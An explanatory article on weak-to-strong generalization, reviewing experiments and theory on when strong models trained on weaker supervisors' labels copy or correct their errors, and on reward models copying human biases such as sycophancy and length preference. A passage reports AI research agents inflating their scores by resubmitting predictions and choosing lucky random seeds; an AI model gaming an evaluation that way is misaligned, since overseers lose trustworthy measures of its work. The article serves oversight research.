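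The formula is equivalent to training on a blend of the two models' answers. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. Ordinary training pulls the student down towards 0.3. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the student's 0.8 is rounded up to 1 and the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident. If the student had given "yes" only 0.4, the target would be 0.075. The loss pushes the student further towards the answer it already favours, whether or not that answer is right. The researchers start $\alpha$ at zero and raise it over the first fifth of training, so that the student is initially guided by the supervisor.

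The loss helped most when the gap between supervisor and student was widest. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than with ordinary training, and on some datasets it helped little or reduced performance.

Agreement with the supervisor also fell, mainly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, the student matched the ground truth more often than it matched its supervisor, although it had trained only on the supervisor's labels. This is the experiment's clearest evidence that labels can point a model to knowledge it already has.

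Simpler ways of discouraging imitation, including stronger weight decay, dropout, restricting fine-tuning to small low-rank updates, and adding random noise to the labels, brought no significant improvement. Keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were very poor, at around 60 per cent accuracy, but not at 70 to 80 per cent. These tests were preliminary and involved little tuning, so they don't rule the methods out.

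### Why was reward modelling so much worse?

One possible reason is low salience. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may readily represent whether a review is positive, but may not naturally represent which of two replies a rater would prefer. To make this preference more salient, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including the bad replies, without showing it which replies the raters had preferred. They then trained it on the weak labels.

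This generative fine-tuning raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. Combined with the ideal stopping point, it brought PGR to between 30 and 40 per cent. The supervisor's labels had not improved, so their errors cannot have been the only obstacle. But humans or stronger models had written some of the replies, and the student may have learned things from them that it could not learn if the work to be judged were beyond anyone's ability.

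Measurement is another difficulty. The "ground truth" here consists of raters' choices, which contain errors. Burns and colleagues plot accuracies between about 60 and 72 per cent, so a PGR of 10 per cent is an improvement of about one point at most.

Random errors in the test labels would not by themselves bias the PGR in either direction. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling model pick the better answer 70, 75 and 90 per cent of the time, which gives a PGR of 25 per cent. If a fifth of the test labels flip at random, the measured accuracies become 62, 65 and 74 per cent, and the PGR is still 25 per cent. However, the gap between supervisor and ceiling shrinks from 20 points to 12, so chance variation in the test has more effect on the PGR.

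Systematic errors in raters' labels can bias the measured gap between the student and the ceiling model. Suppose raters judge 1,000 comparisons, and a shared habit leads them to choose the worse answer in 100. The ceiling model, trained on their labels, learns the habit and repeats all 100 mistakes. The student, trained only on the supervisor's labels, picks the better answer in 60 of those 100, and the supervisor does so in 50. On the other 900 comparisons, the supervisor is right 600 times, the student 660 and the ceiling model 700. In total, the student is right 720 times and the ceiling model 700.

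| | Matches the rater | Picks the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 650 | 650 |
| Student | 700 | 720 |
| Ceiling model | 800 | 700 |
| PGR | 33% | 140% |

The student has a PGR of only 33 per cent, even though it judges quality better than the ceiling model, because the test counts the raters' habit as correct. A weak supervisor could also learn the habit and pass it on, which would change these figures. The low PGR on ChatGPT data could therefore reflect copied errors, a task that base models barely represent, or human tastes that were missing from the weak labels. Burns and colleagues list the difference between language tasks and reward modelling as an open question.

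### Replications on language tasks

Burns and colleagues released their code, and OpenAI announced a $10 million grants programme for further work. In 2024 EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B (half a billion parameters) as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B (8 billion) as the student. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that could show a difference. Another four could not, because all the models were almost perfect on them.

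The benefit of the confidence loss did not replicate as clearly. It beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was too uncertain to rule out chance (p = 0.135). This is consistent with Burns and colleagues, who also saw little benefit for models of roughly these sizes. EleutherAI also tried other losses, probes of the student's internal activations, and filters for suspect labels, but none improved results consistently.

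EleutherAI interprets the effect in Bayesian terms. The supervisor's rules of thumb fit the labels better than the truth does, so the labels are stronger evidence for those rules, but the pretrained student starts with a higher prior on the truth. On this interpretation, weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student not becoming too good at predicting its labels. This is the same trade-off as in the description-length example.

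Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, tested models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on eight datasets covering skills such as arithmetic, planning and logical reasoning. Students again beat their supervisors, although the two gave mostly the same answers, including some wrong ones. When only one was right, it was more often the student. But students also overrode some correct labels, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

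They then had each trained student relabel the data and trained a new copy of it on those labels. This lowered accuracy. EleutherAI had found no consistent benefit from two rounds of a similar procedure. Evidently, a student's confidence in its own answers can help during training, as it did with the confidence loss, even when those answers aren't good enough to replace the supervisor's. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the correct weak labels, students did better than with any mixture that included wrong ones. The labelling errors were therefore still lowering students' accuracy, even where the students had outperformed their supervisors.

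Some of the improvement may come from the supervisor's knowledge as well as the student's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* compared 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the language tasks. Students gained more on tasks where their answers differed more from the supervisor's, after adjusting for how often two models of their accuracy would agree by chance. The paper concludes that the two models have complementary knowledge. If so, a student that combined its own knowledge with everything useful in the supervisor's labels could exceed the usual ceiling.

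A supervisor's accuracy is therefore an incomplete guide to what its student will learn. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) makes this point mathematically for a simplified student that can represent only some patterns in the labels. The student learns only the errors that fit those patterns, so two supervisors with the same accuracy can produce students of different quality. A supervisor also doesn't have to provide labels. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model comment on a stronger model's answers. Once the stronger model revised them, its first-attempt accuracy on a test of following instructions rose from 61.6 to 72.1 per cent.

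### Reward models in 2026

Later experiments with reward models have produced a much wider range of results than the original 10 per cent. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on six public preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised a Llama model with 8 billion, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion supervised a Qwen model with 8 billion. With ordinary training on the weak labels, the larger model beat its supervisor in nine of the 12 combinations of dataset and model pair.

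PGR ranged from about −89 per cent to 1,000 per cent, mostly because some of the gaps were tiny. The gaps in this table are calculated from the gains and PGRs that Le and colleagues report.

| Student and dataset | Gain over supervisor (points) | Gap to ceiling (points) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 1.71 | 5.3 | 32% |
| Llama, PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.91 | 3.4 | 146% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | −3.06 | 3.5 | −88% |
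| Qwen, PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.82 | 0.08 | about 1,000% |

The PGR of 1,000 per cent in the last row exaggerates a gain of under one point. It is so high because training on the correct labels had improved on the supervisor by less than a tenth of a point. The accuracies are more informative here. The average student finished only about one point below the ceiling when tested on the dataset it had trained on.

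That is a better result than in the ChatGPT experiment, where PGR stayed low even when the two models were fairly close in size. But the Llama students had an advantage because they were already instruction-tuned, whereas the students in the OpenAI experiment had only been pretrained. Some of what the Llama students knew about good answers could have come from that earlier tuning. The confidence loss was unreliable here too, beating ordinary training in only six of the 12 combinations.

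Le and colleagues also tested each reward model on other datasets in the same category. The average student fell 6.4 points short of the ceiling there, but they attribute only about 1.2 of those points to the weak labels. Most of the shortfall would remain if the student had trained on correct labels, so a student's poor performance on new kinds of comparison doesn't necessarily mean it copied errors.

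The proposed remedy keeps the student close to its pretrained state. During training, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same answers, and the loss includes a penalty on the squared distance between the two models' final-layer states. With this penalty, the average student matched the ceiling on its own dataset. For Llama on HelpSteer3, the gain over the supervisor rose from 1.71 to 3.57 points. Stopping early raised it to 2.47, and penalising the distance between the weights and their starting values raised it to 2.69. These results support the idea that fitting weak labels can pull a model away from useful knowledge it already has. However, the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 still did worse than its supervisor on one of the other helpfulness datasets.

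AI agents achieved the highest PGR for chat preferences. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base, a student with no preference training. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23 per cent at best. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97 per cent in five days. They worked in parallel, proposing and testing methods and sharing their findings. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000.

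Several of the agents' methods estimate which of the supervisor's labels to trust. One, with a PGR of 78 per cent, prompts the untrained student for its preference in several different wordings and uses the answers to estimate where the supervisor is likely to be wrong. Where the supervisor seems unreliable, the method uses the student's preference as the training label instead. A simpler method, with a PGR of 68 per cent, trains first on the half of the labels the supervisor is most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. The human researchers had used the same student and the same supervisor's labels, so their methods had left most of the student's ability unused.

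The 97 per cent figure is probably somewhat inflated. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and they found ways to raise their scores without improving the method, such as picking lucky random seeds. Wen and colleagues therefore say that tests on new datasets are necessary. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the student's judgments before training were much weaker.

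Wen and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4 to test the method that compares the student's preferences with the supervisor's labels. They used Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. Accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The base model's preferences between the replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for those preferences badly, since the model had to choose A or B in a single token, without reasoning first.

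## Which mistakes does a strong model copy, and which does it correct?

Students in these experiments corrected some of their supervisors' mistakes and copied others. Burns and colleagues suspected that the outcome depends on how easily the student can imitate the mistakes, and they tested this using equally accurate artificial labels with different kinds of error. In theoretical work and later experiments, the outcome also depended on how many labels the student trained on and how much its knowledge differed from the supervisor's.

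### Equally accurate labels, different errors

The first test used SciQ, a dataset of science questions. Burns and colleagues ran the questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and kept its internal activations, a long list of numbers for each question. The student was a linear classifier that used the whole list. The supervisor was the same kind of classifier but used only the first part of the list, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly by ignoring the rest. The supervisor learned from 10,000 correctly labelled questions and then labelled another 13,000 to train the student. The student was barely more accurate than the supervisor, and the two agreed far more often than the supervisor was right.

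The researchers then randomly flipped just enough of the correct labels to match the supervisor's accuracy. A student trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers. The student filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, ending up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips.

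Burns and colleagues also varied the errors in the labels for the language tasks. They flipped correct labels until the error rate matched that of a small model. One version flipped the labels of the longest questions and another the shortest. Others flipped the labels of questions on which the ceiling model was least confident or most confidently correct. PGR varied widely across these versions, even though their labels were equally accurate.

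Students learned errors on the longest questions, a pattern that is easy to detect, much faster than they learned a real small model's errors. When the errors were random flips, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme version, the researchers made the supervisor's verdict trivial to copy by adding it to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from about 20 per cent on the original tasks to 0.2 per cent with ordinary training, and from about 80 per cent to 4.6 per cent with the confidence loss, although the loss still helped on several tasks. The students had the same pretraining and the labels were no worse, so PGR fell because the verdicts were easier to copy. Real raters don't write their verdicts into the prompt, but some of their habits may be almost as easy to detect.

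### Errors that the student cannot represent

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived a limit on how many of its supervisor's errors a student can copy. Their student has a fixed internal representation and learns only a simple function on top of it, such as a final linear layer. It trains to match a weaker teacher's numerical scores. Under the assumptions below,

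$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit}$$

The teacher's error and the student's error are each the average squared difference between that model's scores and the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's scores and the teacher's after training. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12.

The proof treats the teacher, the student and the truth as points, with squared distance measuring how much their scores differ on average. The student can reach only the points that its representation can express, and training moves it to the reachable point closest to the teacher. Suppose the truth is also reachable and the reachable region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Then the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at a right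 angle or wider. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is therefore at least the squared distance from teacher to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

For an unrestricted linear layer, the angle is a right angle and the bound becomes an equality. Of the teacher's 0.20 of error, the student copies the 0.12 that its representation can express and leaves out the other 0.08. A student that could express any error would match the teacher perfectly, with a misfit of zero and an error of 0.20.

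A developer can measure misfit without ground truth because it compares the student only with the teacher. But misfit indicates improvement only when the student has fitted the labels as well as it can, since a student that answered at random would also have a large misfit. The bound also shows how a less accurate teacher can be the better choice. If a teacher has an error of 0.18 and its student has a misfit of 0.03, the bound is 0.15, which is worse than the 0.12 from the teacher with an error of 0.20.

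The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The loss is squared error.
- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, which means that any blend of two of them is also in the set. A linear final layer meets this condition, but a fully fine-tuned network generally does not.
- The student's representation can express the truth exactly.
- The student has unlimited labels.

Charikar and colleagues relax the last two assumptions, which adds error terms that shrink as the representation gets closer to expressing the truth and as the number of labels grows. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, the type of loss that reward models use. It also weakens the convexity assumption by having the student blend several strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as the number of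 models grows.

More labels help in this theorem, but in the OpenAI experiments students got worse as they trained on more of them. The difference is probably that Charikar's student has a fixed representation, so it can never learn the errors that representation can't express. Full fine-tuning changes the representation, so a student can gradually become able to express them.

### Errors that conflict with similar cases

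*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows that a student corrects its teacher's mistakes when it can't fit them without making additional errors. In the paper's example, the teacher is a crude rule for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise leaves it unlabeled.

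A student that only counts words can fit this rule perfectly by giving weight only to "incredible" and "horrible". It then repeats every mistake the rule makes and can only guess about reviews that contain neither word. Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents texts with similar meanings by similar numbers. The rule labels a review positive if it calls a film "an incredible waste of time", but negative if it calls the film "a horrible waste of time". SentenceBERT represents the two phrases similarly, so a classifier that copies the mistake on the first is likely to get the second wrong too.

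The theorem has two main conditions. The first, called expansion, is that correctly and wrongly labelled examples have enough neighbours among each other. In the experiment, neighbours are paraphrases. The second is robustness, which means that the student usually gives neighbours the same answer. If the student is fully robust, its error on one class of reviews is at most

$$d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

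where $d$ is how often the student disagrees with the rule, $\alpha$ is how often the rule is wrong, and $c$ measures expansion. The theorem also requires that $d$ is not too large.

For negative reviews, $d$ was 0.12, $\alpha$ was 0.11 and $c$ was about 0.85, which gives a bound of about 0.09. The bound is below the rule's error, so the student must have corrected some mistakes. The table uses a tighter version of the bound from the same paper and covers only reviews that the rule labelled. The student's error is the worst of five training runs.

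| Reviews | Rule's error | Expansion | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net corrections on positive ones. The positive reviews had more wrong labels and fewer links between correctly and wrongly labelled examples.

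A student able to fit any error would not meet the robustness condition, because it could give two paraphrases opposite verdicts depending on which word they used. A reward model could similarly fit a rater's preference for confident answers. If it represents an answer's tone separately from its content, it can reward a confident tone without changing how it judges the facts, so copying the preference need not raise its loss on other comparisons.

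### Errors that regularization removes

Developers can also limit copying through regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) analyse three ways a student can outperform its teacher. The first two use ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights.

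In the first, the teacher's penalty was too weak, so the teacher fitted some of the random noise in its training data. A student with a suitable penalty can remove part of that noise. If the teacher's penalty was already ideal or too strong, a student with the same type of penalty can't do better. If the student has no penalty and more labels than input dimensions, it recovers the teacher's weights exactly, including the errors.

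In the second case, pretraining has given the student a feature that roughly matches the right answer, and the student's penalty is lighter in the direction of that feature. The student can then beat even an ideally tuned teacher if the feature is accurate enough. In simulations where the feature matched the right answer poorly, the student never beat such a teacher.

The third involves small neural networks and a task with an easy part and a hard part. Moniri and Hassani compare the task to holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which takes both vocabulary and logical reasoning. The teacher learns only the vocabulary, while the student already has the reasoning from pretraining. They prove that one step of training on the teacher's labels can teach the student the vocabulary without erasing the reasoning. Too much training on those labels can make the student forget the reasoning.

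In all three cases, a penalty or a short training run stops the student from fitting the labels completely. Without such a limit, a strong enough student would lose the advantage.

### Would a strong enough student copy everything?

None of these theorems guarantees an improvement for a student that can fit every error and has unlimited labels. Burns and colleagues also expect that, with infinite data, ordinary training would teach the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly.

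But a stronger student may still be unable to imitate its supervisor. Suppose a weak supervisor chooses each label by following one of two rules at random, "the longer answer is better" or "the shorter answer is better". A larger model may have learned both rules but have no single hypothesis that predicts an even mixture of them. To imitate the supervisor, the student has to reproduce its particular errors, which may be harder than doing the task well. This could help explain why larger students copied fewer errors in the OpenAI experiments. It also suggests that the trend would reverse once the student was strong enough to model those errors too.

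A larger student may also move towards the average of the teachers it could plausibly have had, rather than towards its own teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) analyses a student that predicts this average and shows that making the student larger can bring it closer to the average. A reward model that did this would lose one rater's oddities and keep the tastes that most raters share.

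On the Bayesian view, enough equally weighted labels can outweigh a prior that favours the truth. Giving later labels less and less weight, so that the total weight of all labels stays below a fixed limit, could prevent this. In the earlier description-length example, the rater-simulator saved 0.30 nats per label and had to save 3,000 nats to overtake the truth-tracker. If the total weight never exceeded that of 5,000 full-weight labels, the rater-simulator would save at most about 1,500 nats, and the truth-tracker would stay ahead.

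Halving the weight of every label would not achieve this, since the simulator would still overtake after about 20,000 labels. But a fixed limit also restricts what the student can learn from correct labels, and the developer has to set it without knowing how easily the student can learn the raters' errors.

### What the student knows that the supervisor doesn't

A student can't correct a mistake that it would have made anyway. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* therefore measures how similar a student's answers are to its supervisor's before the student trains on the supervisor's labels. The measure adjusts for chance agreement. Two models that are each right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82 per cent by chance. If they agree on 91 per cent, they are halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so they score 0.5. The paper's measure works this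 way but also accounts for the probabilities the models give to each answer.

In the comparison of 12 model pairs described earlier, students that were more similar to their supervisors tended to gain less from weak labels, with a correlation of −0.85. Part of this reflects differences in accuracy between the student and the supervisor. Controlling for that gap reduced the correlation to −0.35, which was still statistically significant. The comparison doesn't show that similarity causes the smaller gains, since that would require making two models less alike without changing how capable they are.

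The same experiment gives an estimate of copying that accounts for what the student doesn't know. Students trained on weak labels correctly answered 71.9 per cent of the questions that the supervisor got wrong but a copy of the student trained on ground truth got right. The supervisor's errors probably caused the students' mistakes on the other 28 per cent or so, even though these students had trained with the confidence loss.

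The students also learned from their supervisors. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ground-truth model got wrong, the students were right 42.2 per cent of the time. Making students disagree with their supervisors more often could therefore remove correct answers as well as wrong ones.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
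| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on ground truth | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling if the student used both models' knowledge | 89.2% |

The averages give a PGR of about 46 per cent. The supervisors were more accurate than the untrained students because they had been fine-tuned for the tasks.

These gains may be harder to achieve with more capable models. Among 130 language models tested on two sets of difficult questions, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, a student model supervised by another AI system will have fewer chances to correct its supervisor's mistakes.

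### How much corruption can training tolerate?

Studies of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) show how much a model's existing knowledge affects its tolerance of wrong labels. In RLVR, a model writes a solution, and a program rewards it if the final answer matches an answer key. RLVR uses no learned reward model, but a mistake in the key has an effect like a rater's mistake because it rewards a wrong answer.

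In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the correct answers in the answer key with the wrong answer that the model itself gave most often to each problem. The key usually covered 2,048 problems. With up to 30 per cent of the answers replaced, most models did about as well on test problems as they did with a clean key. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even at 70 per cent, but Llama models got worse in those subjects at 50 per cent, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles.

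Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining. The Qwen models had seen much more mathematics than the Llama models, but graph puzzles are rare in pretraining data. In mathematics, Llama earned rewards almost as quickly when graded against a heavily corrupted answer key as against a clean one, which suggests that it was memorizing answers in both cases.

To test this explanation, they further pretrained a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on worked solutions that spelled out the reasoning. After both steps, the model improved in reinforcement learning even with 70 per cent of the answer key corrupted. Without the extra pretraining, fine-tuning on the worked solutions brought no meaningful improvement at that level of corruption. This is good evidence that prior knowledge affects whether a model learns from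 bad labels or is misled by them.

Some reports that models tolerate wrong labels may be exaggerated because some of those labels are actually right. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes this problem in experiments that use a model's answers as the wrong labels, and adds a further check that each answer is wrong. It also separates errors in the answer key from errors in the program that compares answers. Either kind of error can lead to rewards for wrong solutions.

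The 70 per cent figure can't apply to ordinary preference data. A comparison has only two choices, so if 70 per cent of the labels were wrong, they would favour the worse answer overall. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, and a model can memorize a wrong answer to one problem without learning a rule that applies to the next. A rater's habit is more harmful in this respect because it also applies to new comparisons.

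### More labels or better ones?

If extra labels eventually teach a student its supervisor's errors, a developer might do better to buy fewer, more accurate ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They trained Llama 3 8B first on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B and then on a separate set of correct labels. They assumed that a correct label costs ten times as much as one from Qwen, and looked for the best mix at each budget.

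| Budget (units) | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% | 60% |
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

On a small budget, buying weak labels worked better than buying correct ones because the weak labels showed the model what the task was. Once the model had learned most of what it could from them, more weak labels added little and correct ones became more valuable. On the largest budget, buying no weak labels worked best. These results are averages over three language tasks, and the budgets at which the best mix changes would differ with other tasks and prices.

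Adding two worked examples to each prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points at the same cost. Whether those examples had correct or weak labels made little difference, but the quality of the labels used for fine-tuning mattered a great deal. This fits the idea that examples in a prompt mainly show the model what the task is, while fine-tuning on wrong labels can also teach it the errors.

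More capable models needed fewer correct labels. On a broad test of academic knowledge, between 256 and 1,024 correct examples did not reliably bring out what Llama 3 8B knew, but they brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter version knew. GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, reached 92 per cent with ten, though Mallen and Belrose caution that its earlier training may have made this test especially easy. Still, it may be better to give a strong model a few carefully checked labels than many doubtful ones.

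Careful checking only works for questions that somebody can answer, and a student trained on those questions may not improve on harder ones. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, the models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well. So removing the labels that raters are likely to get wrong avoids teaching the student those errors, but doesn't guarantee that it will judge the removed cases well.

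### Do small models make the same kinds of mistakes as people?

Most of this evidence comes from small models standing in for human raters. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make the results look too good, because pretraining teaches language models to predict people but not small models. A future reward model might therefore imitate its human raters much more easily than the students in these experiments imitated their supervisors. The test with the supervisor's verdict in the prompt was meant to simulate this situation.

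How serious the problem is depends on why the rater was wrong. A rater who misses a subtle bug may make scattered, hard-to-predict mistakes, much as a small model does. A rater who prefers longer answers follows a rule about as easy to detect as the artificial errors on long questions, which students learned quickly. Experiments with model supervisors are therefore probably a better guide to the first kind of mistake than the second.

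Burns and colleagues also point out that the large models had probably seen questions like the test questions during pretraining, along with people's correct answers. That may have made the models' knowledge unusually easy to bring out. A model that judges work beyond human ability would have no such answers to draw on. Their image experiment avoided this problem because the student's pretraining used no labels, but the supervisor was again a model, not a person. To test whether the results differ when the errors are human, they suggest having third-graders supervise the strongest models available.

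## Do reward models trained on human labels repeat human mistakes?

Human raters share habits that a small model used in their place may lack. Researchers have looked for several of these habits in reward models trained on human choices: favouring answers that agree with the user, favouring long or heavily formatted answers, and missing factual errors in answers that sound confident. They need to compare how often the raters and the reward model show each habit. Similar rates are consistent with copying, a higher rate in the model suggests amplification, and a lower rate suggests correction.

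Counting how often a reward model ranks one kind of answer first can suggest that it strongly amplifies its raters' bias when it has copied that bias exactly. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer the longer of two answers that differ only in length. A reward model that predicts these raters perfectly gives the longer answer a probability of 0.6, which corresponds to a score about 0.4 points higher. Because it does this for every such pair, it ranks the longer answer first 100 per cent of the time. A fairer test compares the model's probabilities with the share of raters who prefer each answer, or compares the answer it ranks first in each pair with the majority choice of several raters.

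### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for it in both human raters and a reward model. Their data on raters came from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of crowdworkers' choices between answers. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer they chose. But raters also favored truthful answers, and no feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

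*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to judge how far each answer agreed with the user's claim. The grader also judged whether the claim was valid, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a mistake. It graded about 42,000 examples from three datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where users vote on two models' answers to their own prompts; and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user than the one that agreed less.

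| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. When they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52 per cent in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was appropriate because the user was right. The clearest exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters often favoured answers that endorsed an invalid moral claim.

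This may be partly because these voters were judging replies to their own messages. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that a rater who shares the user's misconception will prefer the answer that repeats it, and that having someone else label the answers should weaken this effect. The paper also derives a condition under which the reward model learns the raters' bias. Consider pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If the raters' bias towards agreement is larger than the reward model's average error on those pairs, the model gives the agreeing answers a higher average score.

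A reward model could also become sycophantic even if every label is correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that when a dataset is full of valid user claims, the labels are right to favor agreement, but the model may still learn a general link between agreement and reward. It would then also reward agreeing with users who are wrong.

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. It was trained on human judgments of helpfulness, including the HH-RLHF dataset, and on AI judgments of harmlessness. In each of 266 test cases, a user stated a misconception, and the reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed and a reply that corrected the user. It scored the agreeing reply higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored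 lower 45 per cent of the time.

Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This similarity is weak evidence of copying, because the researchers had ranked difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true. The hardest cases were therefore those where a closely related model was most likely to be wrong. The replies that agreed with the misconceptions were also unusually persuasive, since the researchers had picked each from 4,096 attempts using another reward model's scores.

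A lack of knowledge does not explain all of these mistakes. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before the conversation, the same reward model chose less sycophantic replies. Its weights had not changed, so it could already detect some of the sycophancy it had rewarded.

Later reward models still favour agreeing with users who are wrong. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. All five favoured agreement in more than 24 per cent of cases. The rate was 63 per cent for an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, and 58 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Some of these cases may be ordinary mistakes unrelated to the user's suggestion. The ideal rate is zero, but without the raters' own rate on these questions, we can't tell whether the models copied the raters' bias or amplified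 it.

### Length, formatting, jargon and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people and reward models on the same pairs of answers. GPT-4o rewrote answers so that the two versions in a pair differed mainly in one feature, such as padding or the use of technical terms. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice was taken as the human preference. The reward models were four open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset.

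| Feature added to the answer | People preferred it | Reward models preferred it | Reward models compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists and other structure | About 90% | 89.5% | About the same |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | Much more often |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | Much more often |
| Vagueness | Far less often than the models | About 61% | Much more often |
| Agreeable tone | About 50% | Slightly less | Slightly less often |

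Most of the people in the test disliked length, jargon and vagueness, so the reward models' bias towards all three did not simply come from these people's preferences. But the three people who judged vagueness were the researchers themselves, and none of the people in the test had labelled the training data. Skywork combines several datasets, at least one of which contains deliberately constructed wrong answers, so some of its labels did not come from raters choosing between ordinary answers.

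In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one answer was structured, it was preferred 65.5 per cent of the time. A model that learned this tendency could easily pick the structured version in 90 per cent of pairs that differ in little else, as in the example about length. When only one answer contained jargon, it was preferred just 54.4 per cent of the time. An answer full of technical terms may have won because an expert wrote it, not because of the terms. A model that learns to reward the terms then misjudges the answer when a test adds them without adding expertise. In that case, the reward model would acquire a bias even if all the labels were right.

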